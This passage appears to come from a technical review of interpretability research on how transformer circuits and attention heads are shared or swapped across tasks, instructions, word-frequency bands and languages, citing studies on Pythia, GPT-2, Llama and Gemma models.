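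Armstrong also compared two system prompts in six models, one asking for answers as a survey respondent and the other as a helpful assistant. The head scores under the two prompts were similar in five models, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.86. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the correlation was −0.31, and the ten heads that carried the effect under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. Removing those ten heads would probably change the model's answers under both prompts, so a specificity test would classify them as shared without detecting the reversal.

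## Swapping circuits between conditions

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same job. Suppose a model has two routes from "hot" to "cold", and either is enough alone. A search that removes connections one at a time can delete either route, because the other still produces the answer. A tiny difference between two sets of prompts could decide which route the search keeps, even if the model handles both sets in the same way. Chen and colleagues call this circuit non-uniqueness, and their two circuits for the recipient task are an example.

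Researchers can check for this by running one condition's circuit on another condition's inputs, with the rest of the model disabled. The ablation tests instead removed a set of components and left the rest of the model working.

### How a swap works

To test an antonym circuit on comparatives, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Pair each comparative prompt with one that has the same instruction but a different adjective, such as "hot" with "tall".
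2. Run the model on the "tall" prompt and save the value on every connection.
3. Run it on the "hot" prompt, but use the saved values for every connection outside the antonym circuit.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers "hotter" to "taller".

Only the list of connections comes from the antonym task. All the values come from comparative prompts. The usual score is the circuit's faithfulness on the new task:

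$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Here *m* is the logit of "hotter" minus the logit of "taller". If *m* is 6 in the full model, −6 when every connection carries "tall", and 3 when only the antonym circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 6)/(6 + 6), or 0.75. A score near 0 would mean that comparatives depend on connections the antonym circuit lacks.

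### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the most thorough use of swaps so far. Subhabrata Dutta and Iryna Gurevych worked on both this paper and the study in which Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed that instructions select circuits.

The prompt contains no instruction, only five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in the models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers took three samples of words for each condition and used ACDC to extract a circuit for each sample from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

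The circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own condition, and removing any of the 75 circuits left accuracy below 0.5%.

To test whether the differences between circuits matter, the researchers started with the core, the connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections they labelled specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Transfer efficiency compares the gains:

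$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{|B|-1}\sum_{b' \neq b}\Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

*B* is the set of conditions, Δ_b is the gain on the condition the connections came from, and Δ_{b→b′} is the gain on another condition. A value of 1 means the connections help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means they help only the condition they came from.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
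|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

In every model, circuits from different bands were less similar than circuits from the same band, by a very small but statistically reliable amount. In Pythia-1.4B, similarity was 0.366 between bands and only 0.385 between two extractions from the same band, so the low similarity between bands is not enough to show that rare and common words use different circuits. Same-band circuits were also interchangeable, since across the five models a circuit tested on another sample's data kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy.

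The transfer figures are high, but they probably reflect more than the "band-specific" connections. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone scores 0.124 and the full circuits average 0.879, a difference of 0.755. The reported gain from adding the "band-specific" connections is 0.756. The two figures agree this closely in all five models, so the researchers seem to have added every connection outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. Their breakdown supports this, because connections found in only one condition contributed almost nothing. The transfer test therefore shows that whole circuits work on other bands, but it is weaker evidence that the connections unique to one band serve a general purpose.

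Those unique connections look mostly like noise. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three extractions for their band. In an independent ranking by importance, 59% to 84% of them fell below the cut-off for a circuit of that size. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99% or more of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

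Attention heads are involved in 75% to 93% of the unique connections, about what a random selection would give, since 85% to 94% of all the connections in these models start at a head. This share is therefore little evidence that the specialisation lies in heads. The kinds of head are more informative, because heads that attend mainly to the first token, or that spread their attention widely, were overrepresented among the unique connections, while the heads known to perform copying were concentrated in the core.

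### Where the circuits were not quite interchangeable

Averaging the scores from both directions of a swap can hide a poor result in one of them. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1% on the two bands of more common words, but circuits from the common-word bands scored only 71.7% on the rare-word bands. The rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits, which probably explains the asymmetry. A researcher who tested only common-word circuits on rare words would have found a loss of about 20 points even though the task was the same.

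Circuits also did slightly better on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. The researchers attribute this advantage to how they disabled connections, because it vanished when they used zeros. In the three largest models, however, zeros reduced accuracy to almost nothing, leaving little to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07. This wasn't statistically significant but was larger than before, so a small amount of real specialisation remains possible.

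The study's other causal test provides less evidence than it appears to. The researchers copied the residual-stream vector at the final position from a run on one band into a run on another, and in the four larger models the output followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time. This figure is for the layer where copying worked best, which in most models was the last or nearly the last. By that layer the vector probably contains the answer, so copying it would work even if the two runs had reached their answers in completely different ways.

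A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, gave similar results. Transfer efficiency between bands was 94% to 99%, and only one of the five models had a significant advantage on its own band.

### A cue that changes the mechanism

High transfer is informative only if the method can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore built a task with two known ways to reach an answer. Each prompt starts with a cue token, followed by six random tokens and then a query that repeats one of the six. Under one cue, the model must find where the query appeared earlier and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the six tokens and give the query's partner from a fixed table memorised in training.

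They trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, and seven learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, they checked whether the rules used different components. In one model, disabling the heads in the last three layers reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Disabling the MLP blocks in those layers reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven models passed this check. The seventh failed because it also used attention for recall.

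The method then detected the difference in all six:

| Measure | Same cue | Different cues |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a swapped circuit | about 1.00 | 0.58 |

Accuracy here is how often the model prefers the right answer to the one the other rule would give, so 0.58 is not much better than guessing. Transfer efficiency between the two cues was −0.056, so the connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

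Changing the cue is the closest analogue in the study to changing the instruction. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can require different answers, just as "hot" requires "cold" or "hotter" depending on one word of the instruction. Changing word frequency does not change the task, since the model copies the target in every frequency band.

The control doesn't show that the method could distinguish two partly overlapping sets of heads in a pretrained model. The researchers kept only models in which one rule depended on heads and the other on MLP blocks, which is about as large a difference as a transformer allows. Antonyms and comparatives, by contrast, both need heads and MLP blocks.

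It also leaves out how the cue selects the route. The corrupted prompts in this experiment keep the cue and change the other tokens. A connection that carries only the cue therefore has the same value in both runs, and ACDC can remove it without affecting the output. The resulting circuits show only what the model does after it has read the cue. Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute the selection step to the instruction vector. Finding that step would require pairs of prompts with the same query and different cues.

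### What carries over to instructions

The warning about structure applies fully here. Bigoulaeva and colleagues inferred task-specific circuits from differences in head activity and did not run one task's circuit on the other task. Such differences can arise between two circuits extracted for the same task, so a comparison of instructions also needs a baseline from paraphrases.

The finding of only one mechanism came from tests that held the task fixed, so it does not carry over to different tasks. When the researchers swapped circuits between tasks, the swaps failed. Copying circuits scored at most 17% on choosing "is" or "are" in the smallest model and at most 7% in the others, and the "is" or "are" circuits scored zero on copying. Antonyms and comparatives have far more in common than those two tasks do, so partial transfer between them seems most likely.

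Running the test on heads usually means keeping all of each head's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping them all raised the core's accuracy from 12% to 97%. The antonym heads could therefore do well on comparatives because the extra connections supply what the antonym circuit lacks.

### Overlap as a guide to transfer

Swapping circuits takes more work than comparing two lists, so it would be convenient if overlap predicted the results of swaps. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) examined this in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they could find that was at least 85% faithful, then ran the circuits on one another's tasks.

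Across all pairs of tasks, faithfulness correlated with component overlap at 0.86 and with connection overlap at 0.83. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and near-identical ones succeed. Intermediate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Two number-comparison tasks had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each task's circuit worked well on the other.

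Overlap between two circuits is symmetric, but how well each circuit performs the other's task can differ, so a single overlap score can't predict both results. Hanna and colleagues point out that the category circuit was much larger than the others, which made it more likely to contain what another task needed. Transfer also depends on which connections the circuits share, since some, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, are often essential.

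Variants of a single task show the same problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports circuit swaps for 136 pairs of variants, such as the same sentence in the active and the passive. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The median similarities between the circuits' connections were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45, respectively, so overlap did not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer.

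The paper also shows why a successful swap can mislead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. The researchers then extracted one circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, matching or exceeding the separate circuits on their own tasks. Almost all its connections came from one or both of those circuits, so it apparently combined two mechanisms. An antonym circuit that works on comparatives may likewise contain a separate route for each task, so the researcher would need to check whether a smaller circuit still transfers.

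### Calculating an expression or spelling it out

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, come closest to swapping circuits between two instructions in pretrained models. They gave five models the same arithmetic expressions and asked for either the result or the expression in words. For "2 * 1 + 3", the answers are "5" and "two times one plus three". The circuit for each task was the 2.5% of connections with the highest EAP-IG scores, so the two circuits in each model were the same size.

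The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit on both tasks. It includes the subject–verb agreement circuit to show roughly how well an unrelated circuit does.

| Model | Calculate: own circuit | Calculate: spelling circuit | Calculate: agreement circuit | Spell out: own circuit | Spell out: calculation circuit | Spell out: agreement circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
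| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Neither the spelling circuit nor the calculation circuit can fully replace the other, but both do better than the unrelated agreement circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling circuit seems to transfer better. It reaches 71% of the calculation circuit's score in the calculation condition, while the calculation circuit reaches 47% of the spelling circuit's score in the spelling condition. Most of this difference disappears after subtracting the agreement circuit's score, which leaves each circuit with about half of the other's score. The two instructions evidently use some of the same connections.

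Kisako and colleagues also changed the format of the arithmetic but not the request, writing "two times one plus three" and expecting "five". This serves as a baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for numerals and number words each reached at least 90% of the other's score when swapped, so the request mattered more than the format. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the number-word circuit scored 0.26 on calculations with numerals, about the same as the spelling circuit.

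The two requests also differ in difficulty, because the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. The model needs only the first number to produce "two" but all three to produce "5". Some of the difference between the circuits may therefore disappear with a pair of instructions better matched in difficulty.

Kisako and colleagues mainly compared arithmetic with language. Overlap between circuits was generally low, but higher for pairs such as the two formats of arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation circuit scored 0.25 on subject–verb agreement, −0.01 on choosing "he" or "she" and 0.05 on naming a category, compared with 0.79 to 1.60 for the tasks' own circuits. They conclude that the two abilities use largely separate circuits, but add that low overlap doesn't guarantee independence, since a few shared connections may account for much of a circuit's effect. Their circuits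 include MLP blocks as well as heads, so the separation could be mostly in the MLP blocks.

### Heads shared by different steps of reasoning

Earlier work kept only attention heads and found much more sharing. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures, such as "Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus." They divided the model's written reasoning into ten steps, each requiring it to choose the next fact, copy a statement or infer a new one. They scored the heads separately for each kind of step, kept the important ones, and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages.

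Dutta and colleagues found that the heads they selected for inference also performed well on choosing and copying, though they had expected a distinct circuit for each kind of step. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to retain over 90% of its accuracy. The researchers suggest that inference includes the other two operations, because the model has to find the relevant fact and copy part of it.

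However, a set as large as four hundred heads could easily contain several mechanisms. Testing a random set of the same size would show how much the result depends on choosing the right heads. The ten steps also come from one answer to one prompt, so the instruction never changes. Each retained head kept all its connections and could still respond to the text so far, so it may have carried quite different information at each step.

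## One head carrying different signals

An attention head can carry different signals for two instructions because it reads from and writes to many directions in the residual stream. A list of active heads doesn't show which directions each head used.

Suppose, in an invented model, that earlier heads have stored the instruction at the full stop as a pair of numbers. The first is large if the request is for an antonym, and the second is large if it is for a comparative. The full stop's vector is therefore (2, 0) under one instruction and (0, 2) under the other. In both cases, a head at "hot" puts 0.8 of its attention on the full stop, and its value-output matrix keeps the first number and halves the second. Ignoring the remaining attention, the head's output is

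$$0.8\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{or}\quad 0.8\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first number leads later MLP blocks to raise "cold" and the second leads them to raise "hotter", the model answers both prompts correctly. The head attends to the same token with the same weight each time, and its participation rate is 1 under both instructions. But the two messages are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0 on a scale from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

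Removing this head would break both tasks, but deleting only the first number from its output would break the antonym task and leave the comparative task intact. Two instructions can therefore be separable inside a head even when removing whole heads suggests that they rely on exactly the same ones.

### A head that names different tasks

Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaves somewhat like the invented head. Yang and colleagues read its output as "cities" for questions about capitals and "companies" for questions about manufacturers. The output was also "cities" when the prompt listed countries with their capitals and gave no instruction, so it seems to depend more on the task than on the style of the prompt. Their control patches from related tasks showed that differences like this affect the answer.

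Head 22 of layer 13 is closer to the adjective pair. It produced "opposite" for the antonym of "push" and "multiple" when the prompt gave examples of plurals and ended with "mouse". Those two prompts differ in query and style as well as task. A noun such as "friend", which has both an antonym and a plural, would allow a fairer comparison.

### Two tasks with 25 heads in common

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, had earlier found two tasks that shared most of their heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, but used some of them differently. One task was to identify the recipient in a sentence. The other was to name the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

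They used patching to work backwards from the answer. They found the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then the heads with the largest effect on those, and kept the top 2% at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 heads. Four more belonged only to the recipient circuit and three only to the colour circuit, so the Jaccard similarity was 25/32, or 78%. Two random lists of the same lengths would share about two heads.

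The overlap was lower for a third task, completing a date range with a later year. It shared three of its 18 components with the recipient circuit and four with the colour circuit.

Most of the shared heads have similar functions in both tasks. Some detect a repeated word, and others copy an answer from earlier in the prompt. The main difference is in how the model directs the copying heads. In the recipient task, three "inhibition heads" steer them away from the name that appears twice, while in the colour task three other heads steer them towards the object in the question.

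The inhibition heads are still active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over the colours without picking out the wrong ones. Patching in their outputs from another prompt improved the model's preference for the right colour by 1% to 3%. Merullo and colleagues left these heads out of the colour circuit because they measured whether the heads helped, whereas a count of active heads could have included them in both circuits.

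They then tried to improve GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the colour task. The model always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same to a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the fourth head raised it to 78.1%.

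The researchers needed to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the repair is not a way to improve the model at the task. The fourth head's effect is unsurprising, since it directly lowers the scores of the wrong colours. The better evidence is that the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. These later heads can evidently use the inhibition signal in the colour task, although the model doesn't normally produce a useful one there.

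The overlap was much lower in larger models. In a preliminary comparison, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the ten recipient heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in both tasks. Four copied the word they attended to and one suppressed it. A larger model has more heads that can copy a word, so two tasks can use the same method even when their top ten heads are different.

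### Tracing what makes a head attend

Merullo and colleagues studied each head individually to work out what it was doing. The ACC++ method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* automates part of this by identifying, for a single prompt, the signals that cause each head to attend where it does.

A head's attention to a token depends on a score, which the method splits into separate channels:

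$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

Here *x_d* is the vector at the destination, the token where the head is working, and *x_s* is the vector at the source, the token it may attend to. The matrix *Ω* combines the head's query and key weights and is fixed after training. Singular value decomposition divides *Ω* into pairs of directions, *u_k* and *v_k*, each pair with a strength *σ_k*. Each pair is a channel, and it contributes a lot to the score when the destination vector is large along *u_k* and the source vector is large along *v_k*. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels.

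A head can produce the same attention score from different signals. Suppose a head has two channels, with strengths 3 and 2. In one prompt, the first channel has a value of 1 at the destination and 2 at the source, which gives 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. In another, the second channel has values of 1 and 3, which gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. If the other tokens' scores are also the same, the head attends to the source equally strongly in both prompts, but through different channels.

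For a real example, take the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Kelly". Head 9 of layer 9 attends from the final "to" to "Kelly". ACC++ finds the cause as follows:

1. Write the vector at "to" as the sum of its token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks.
2. Split each of these outputs along the head's 64 channels. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
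3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention on "Kelly". The estimate has to consider the other tokens too, because a signal that raised every token's score equally would leave the attention unchanged.
4. Remove the candidates from the calculation, starting with the one that has the largest estimated effect, until the attention on "Kelly" falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

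The method repeats these steps for the source side, "Kelly", and then for each earlier head that supplied a signal. The full trace starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer and works back towards the input. It needs only one ordinary run of the model, without a contrasting prompt.

The threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or about 0.17 for 15 tokens. The researchers chose it by looking at how attention weights are distributed, and they acknowledge it is a rule of thumb.

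On the recipient task, the traces in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 connections on average, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single channel. Removing some of the signals from the residual stream affected the model's performance much more than removing random signals did, so the signals matter for the answer as well as for attention.

ACC++ has two limitations that would matter in a study of instructions. First, it explains where a head attends but not what it copies. If the invented head at the start of this section attended to the full stop under both instructions simply because it is a full stop, ACC++ would find the same cause in both runs and miss the difference between the two messages. Second, the trace stops at MLP blocks, so if an MLP block supplies a signal, ACC++ doesn't show which earlier components caused that signal.

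### Families of prompts within one task

The researchers traced circuits for the recipient task using 15 sentence templates, each in two versions that differed in which name came first. They described each circuit as a set of connections labelled by channel, measured the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits (1 minus their similarity), and grouped similar circuits together.

The circuits grouped by the order of the names in GPT-2 small and by the wording in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2 2B, they did not group clearly by either. Two circuits from the same template were on average almost as far apart as two circuits from the dataset as a whole. The researchers suggest that Gemma is sensitive to finer details of the prompt. Noise in the traces could also produce this result, for example if many attention weights lie close to the threshold.

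The groups were least distinct when the researchers described the circuits only by their heads and MLP blocks, more distinct when they listed connections, and most distinct when they included the channels. Finer descriptions tend to make any two circuits look less alike, but random differences would not group them by template. Much of the difference between these prompts' circuits is therefore in the connections and signals, which a list of heads leaves out.

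Head 9 of layer 9 belongs to both groups in GPT-2 small. The signals it receives at the final "to" point in partly opposite directions in the two groups, with a negative cosine similarity. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, the recipient is Kelly, the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair", and another head adds a matching signal to the final "to". Head 9 attends to "Kelly" because these two signals match.

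That cue would give the wrong name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the recipient is named first. There the head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. It copies the recipient's name in both cases, but the model identifies the recipient differently.

The labels are approximate. A language model wrote each one after reading passages in which the signal was strong, and another step tested whether the label fitted those passages better than random ones. About 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The "second item" label fits its passages well, since they include "IRS-1 and IRS-2" and pairs of variables named *x* and *y*. The negative similarity doesn't depend on the labels, but it comes from comparing one representative circuit from each group, so it may not hold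 for every prompt.

Pythia's sensitivity to wording sometimes comes from an incidental repeated word. One template contains the phrase "commuting to the station", so "to" appears twice in the prompt. Head 5 of layer 4, which detects the repeated name, also becomes active at the second "to" and helps to distinguish it from the first. Similarly, if one wording of the antonym instruction repeated a word and another did not, the two wordings could activate a head in different places for reasons unrelated to antonyms.

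### The same task in four languages

The researchers next translated the recipient task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Including the English version, they had 800 prompts. In both mGPT, a multilingual model, and Gemma-2 2B, most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages.

The signals differed more. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with some mixing between Spanish and Portuguese. Some signals therefore seem to work across languages, and others in only one. In Gemma, the circuits grouped by language and not by the order of the names.

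Languages that linguists consider more closely related also had more similar circuits. The table shows how the average distance between two languages' circuits correlates with two measures of the distance between the languages themselves.

| Model | Distance in grammar | Distance in ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

These correlations come from only six pairs of languages, and the researchers call them suggestive. Three pairs include English and the other three are pairs of Romance languages, so the correlations could mostly reflect the contrast between English and the Romance languages.

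In this experiment, many signals changed with the words even though the task was the same in all four languages. If the same heads carried different signals for the antonym and comparative instructions, some of the difference could again come from wording. Comparing signals therefore requires the same baseline as comparing heads, which is the variation across paraphrases of one instruction.

### What equal participation rates can hide

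A head may participate equally often under two instructions but receive or send different signals under each. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report high overlap in early layers, which is therefore consistent with their claim that those layers process every instruction in nearly the same way, but does not establish it.

A more informative count would record each head together with the channel it uses. In the invented example, the head's rate is 1 under both instructions. The rate for its first direction would be 1 for antonyms and 0 for comparatives, and its second direction would have the reverse. However, there would be many more things to count. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 10,296 possible connections into them, each with 64 channels, for a total of 658,944 combinations. Small samples would produce many accidental differences, so checks such as splitting the sample would become more important.

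An average over a family of prompts can also describe a circuit that the model never uses. Suppose a head receives a signal of +1 along some channel on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The average is 0, so the channel looks inactive even though it carries a strong signal on every prompt. In GPT-2 small, pooling prompts with both name orders could partly cancel the signals to head 9 of layer 9. Methods that average a head's output over a task's prompts before patching it into another run carry the same risk.

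Tracing each prompt separately and grouping the results before averaging would avoid this problem. *Query Circuits* also argues for explaining a model's answers to individual prompts, on the grounds that a circuit for a general ability doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer.

### Why the list of heads still matters

Knowing which heads a model uses is still useful because ablation usually removes a whole head, along with every signal it carries. For example, removing head 25 of layer 16 to stop Llama from naming capitals could also impair its answers about manufacturers. Overlap between the heads used for two tasks is a sign that ablating heads for one task may impair the other, even if the shared heads do different things in each.

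Knowing a head's role in one task can also help with another. Merullo and colleagues chose the four heads for their repair based on what they did in the recipient task, and changing them had the predicted effect on the colour task. However, they had to specify where the heads should attend as well as which heads to change.

A list of the heads that usually carry a task would let a monitor ignore most of the others. The strength of these heads' outputs is informative by itself. When Yang and colleagues added more worked examples to a prompt, accuracy rose along with the number or output strength of the lexical task heads in 14 of 17 tasks. They also corrected some of the model's wrong answers by replacing these heads' outputs with amplified averages from prompts it had answered correctly.

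The strength of head 25's response alone doesn't identify the task, because the head could respond as strongly to a question about companies as to one about capitals. A monitor for hidden commands would also need to read the direction of the head's output.
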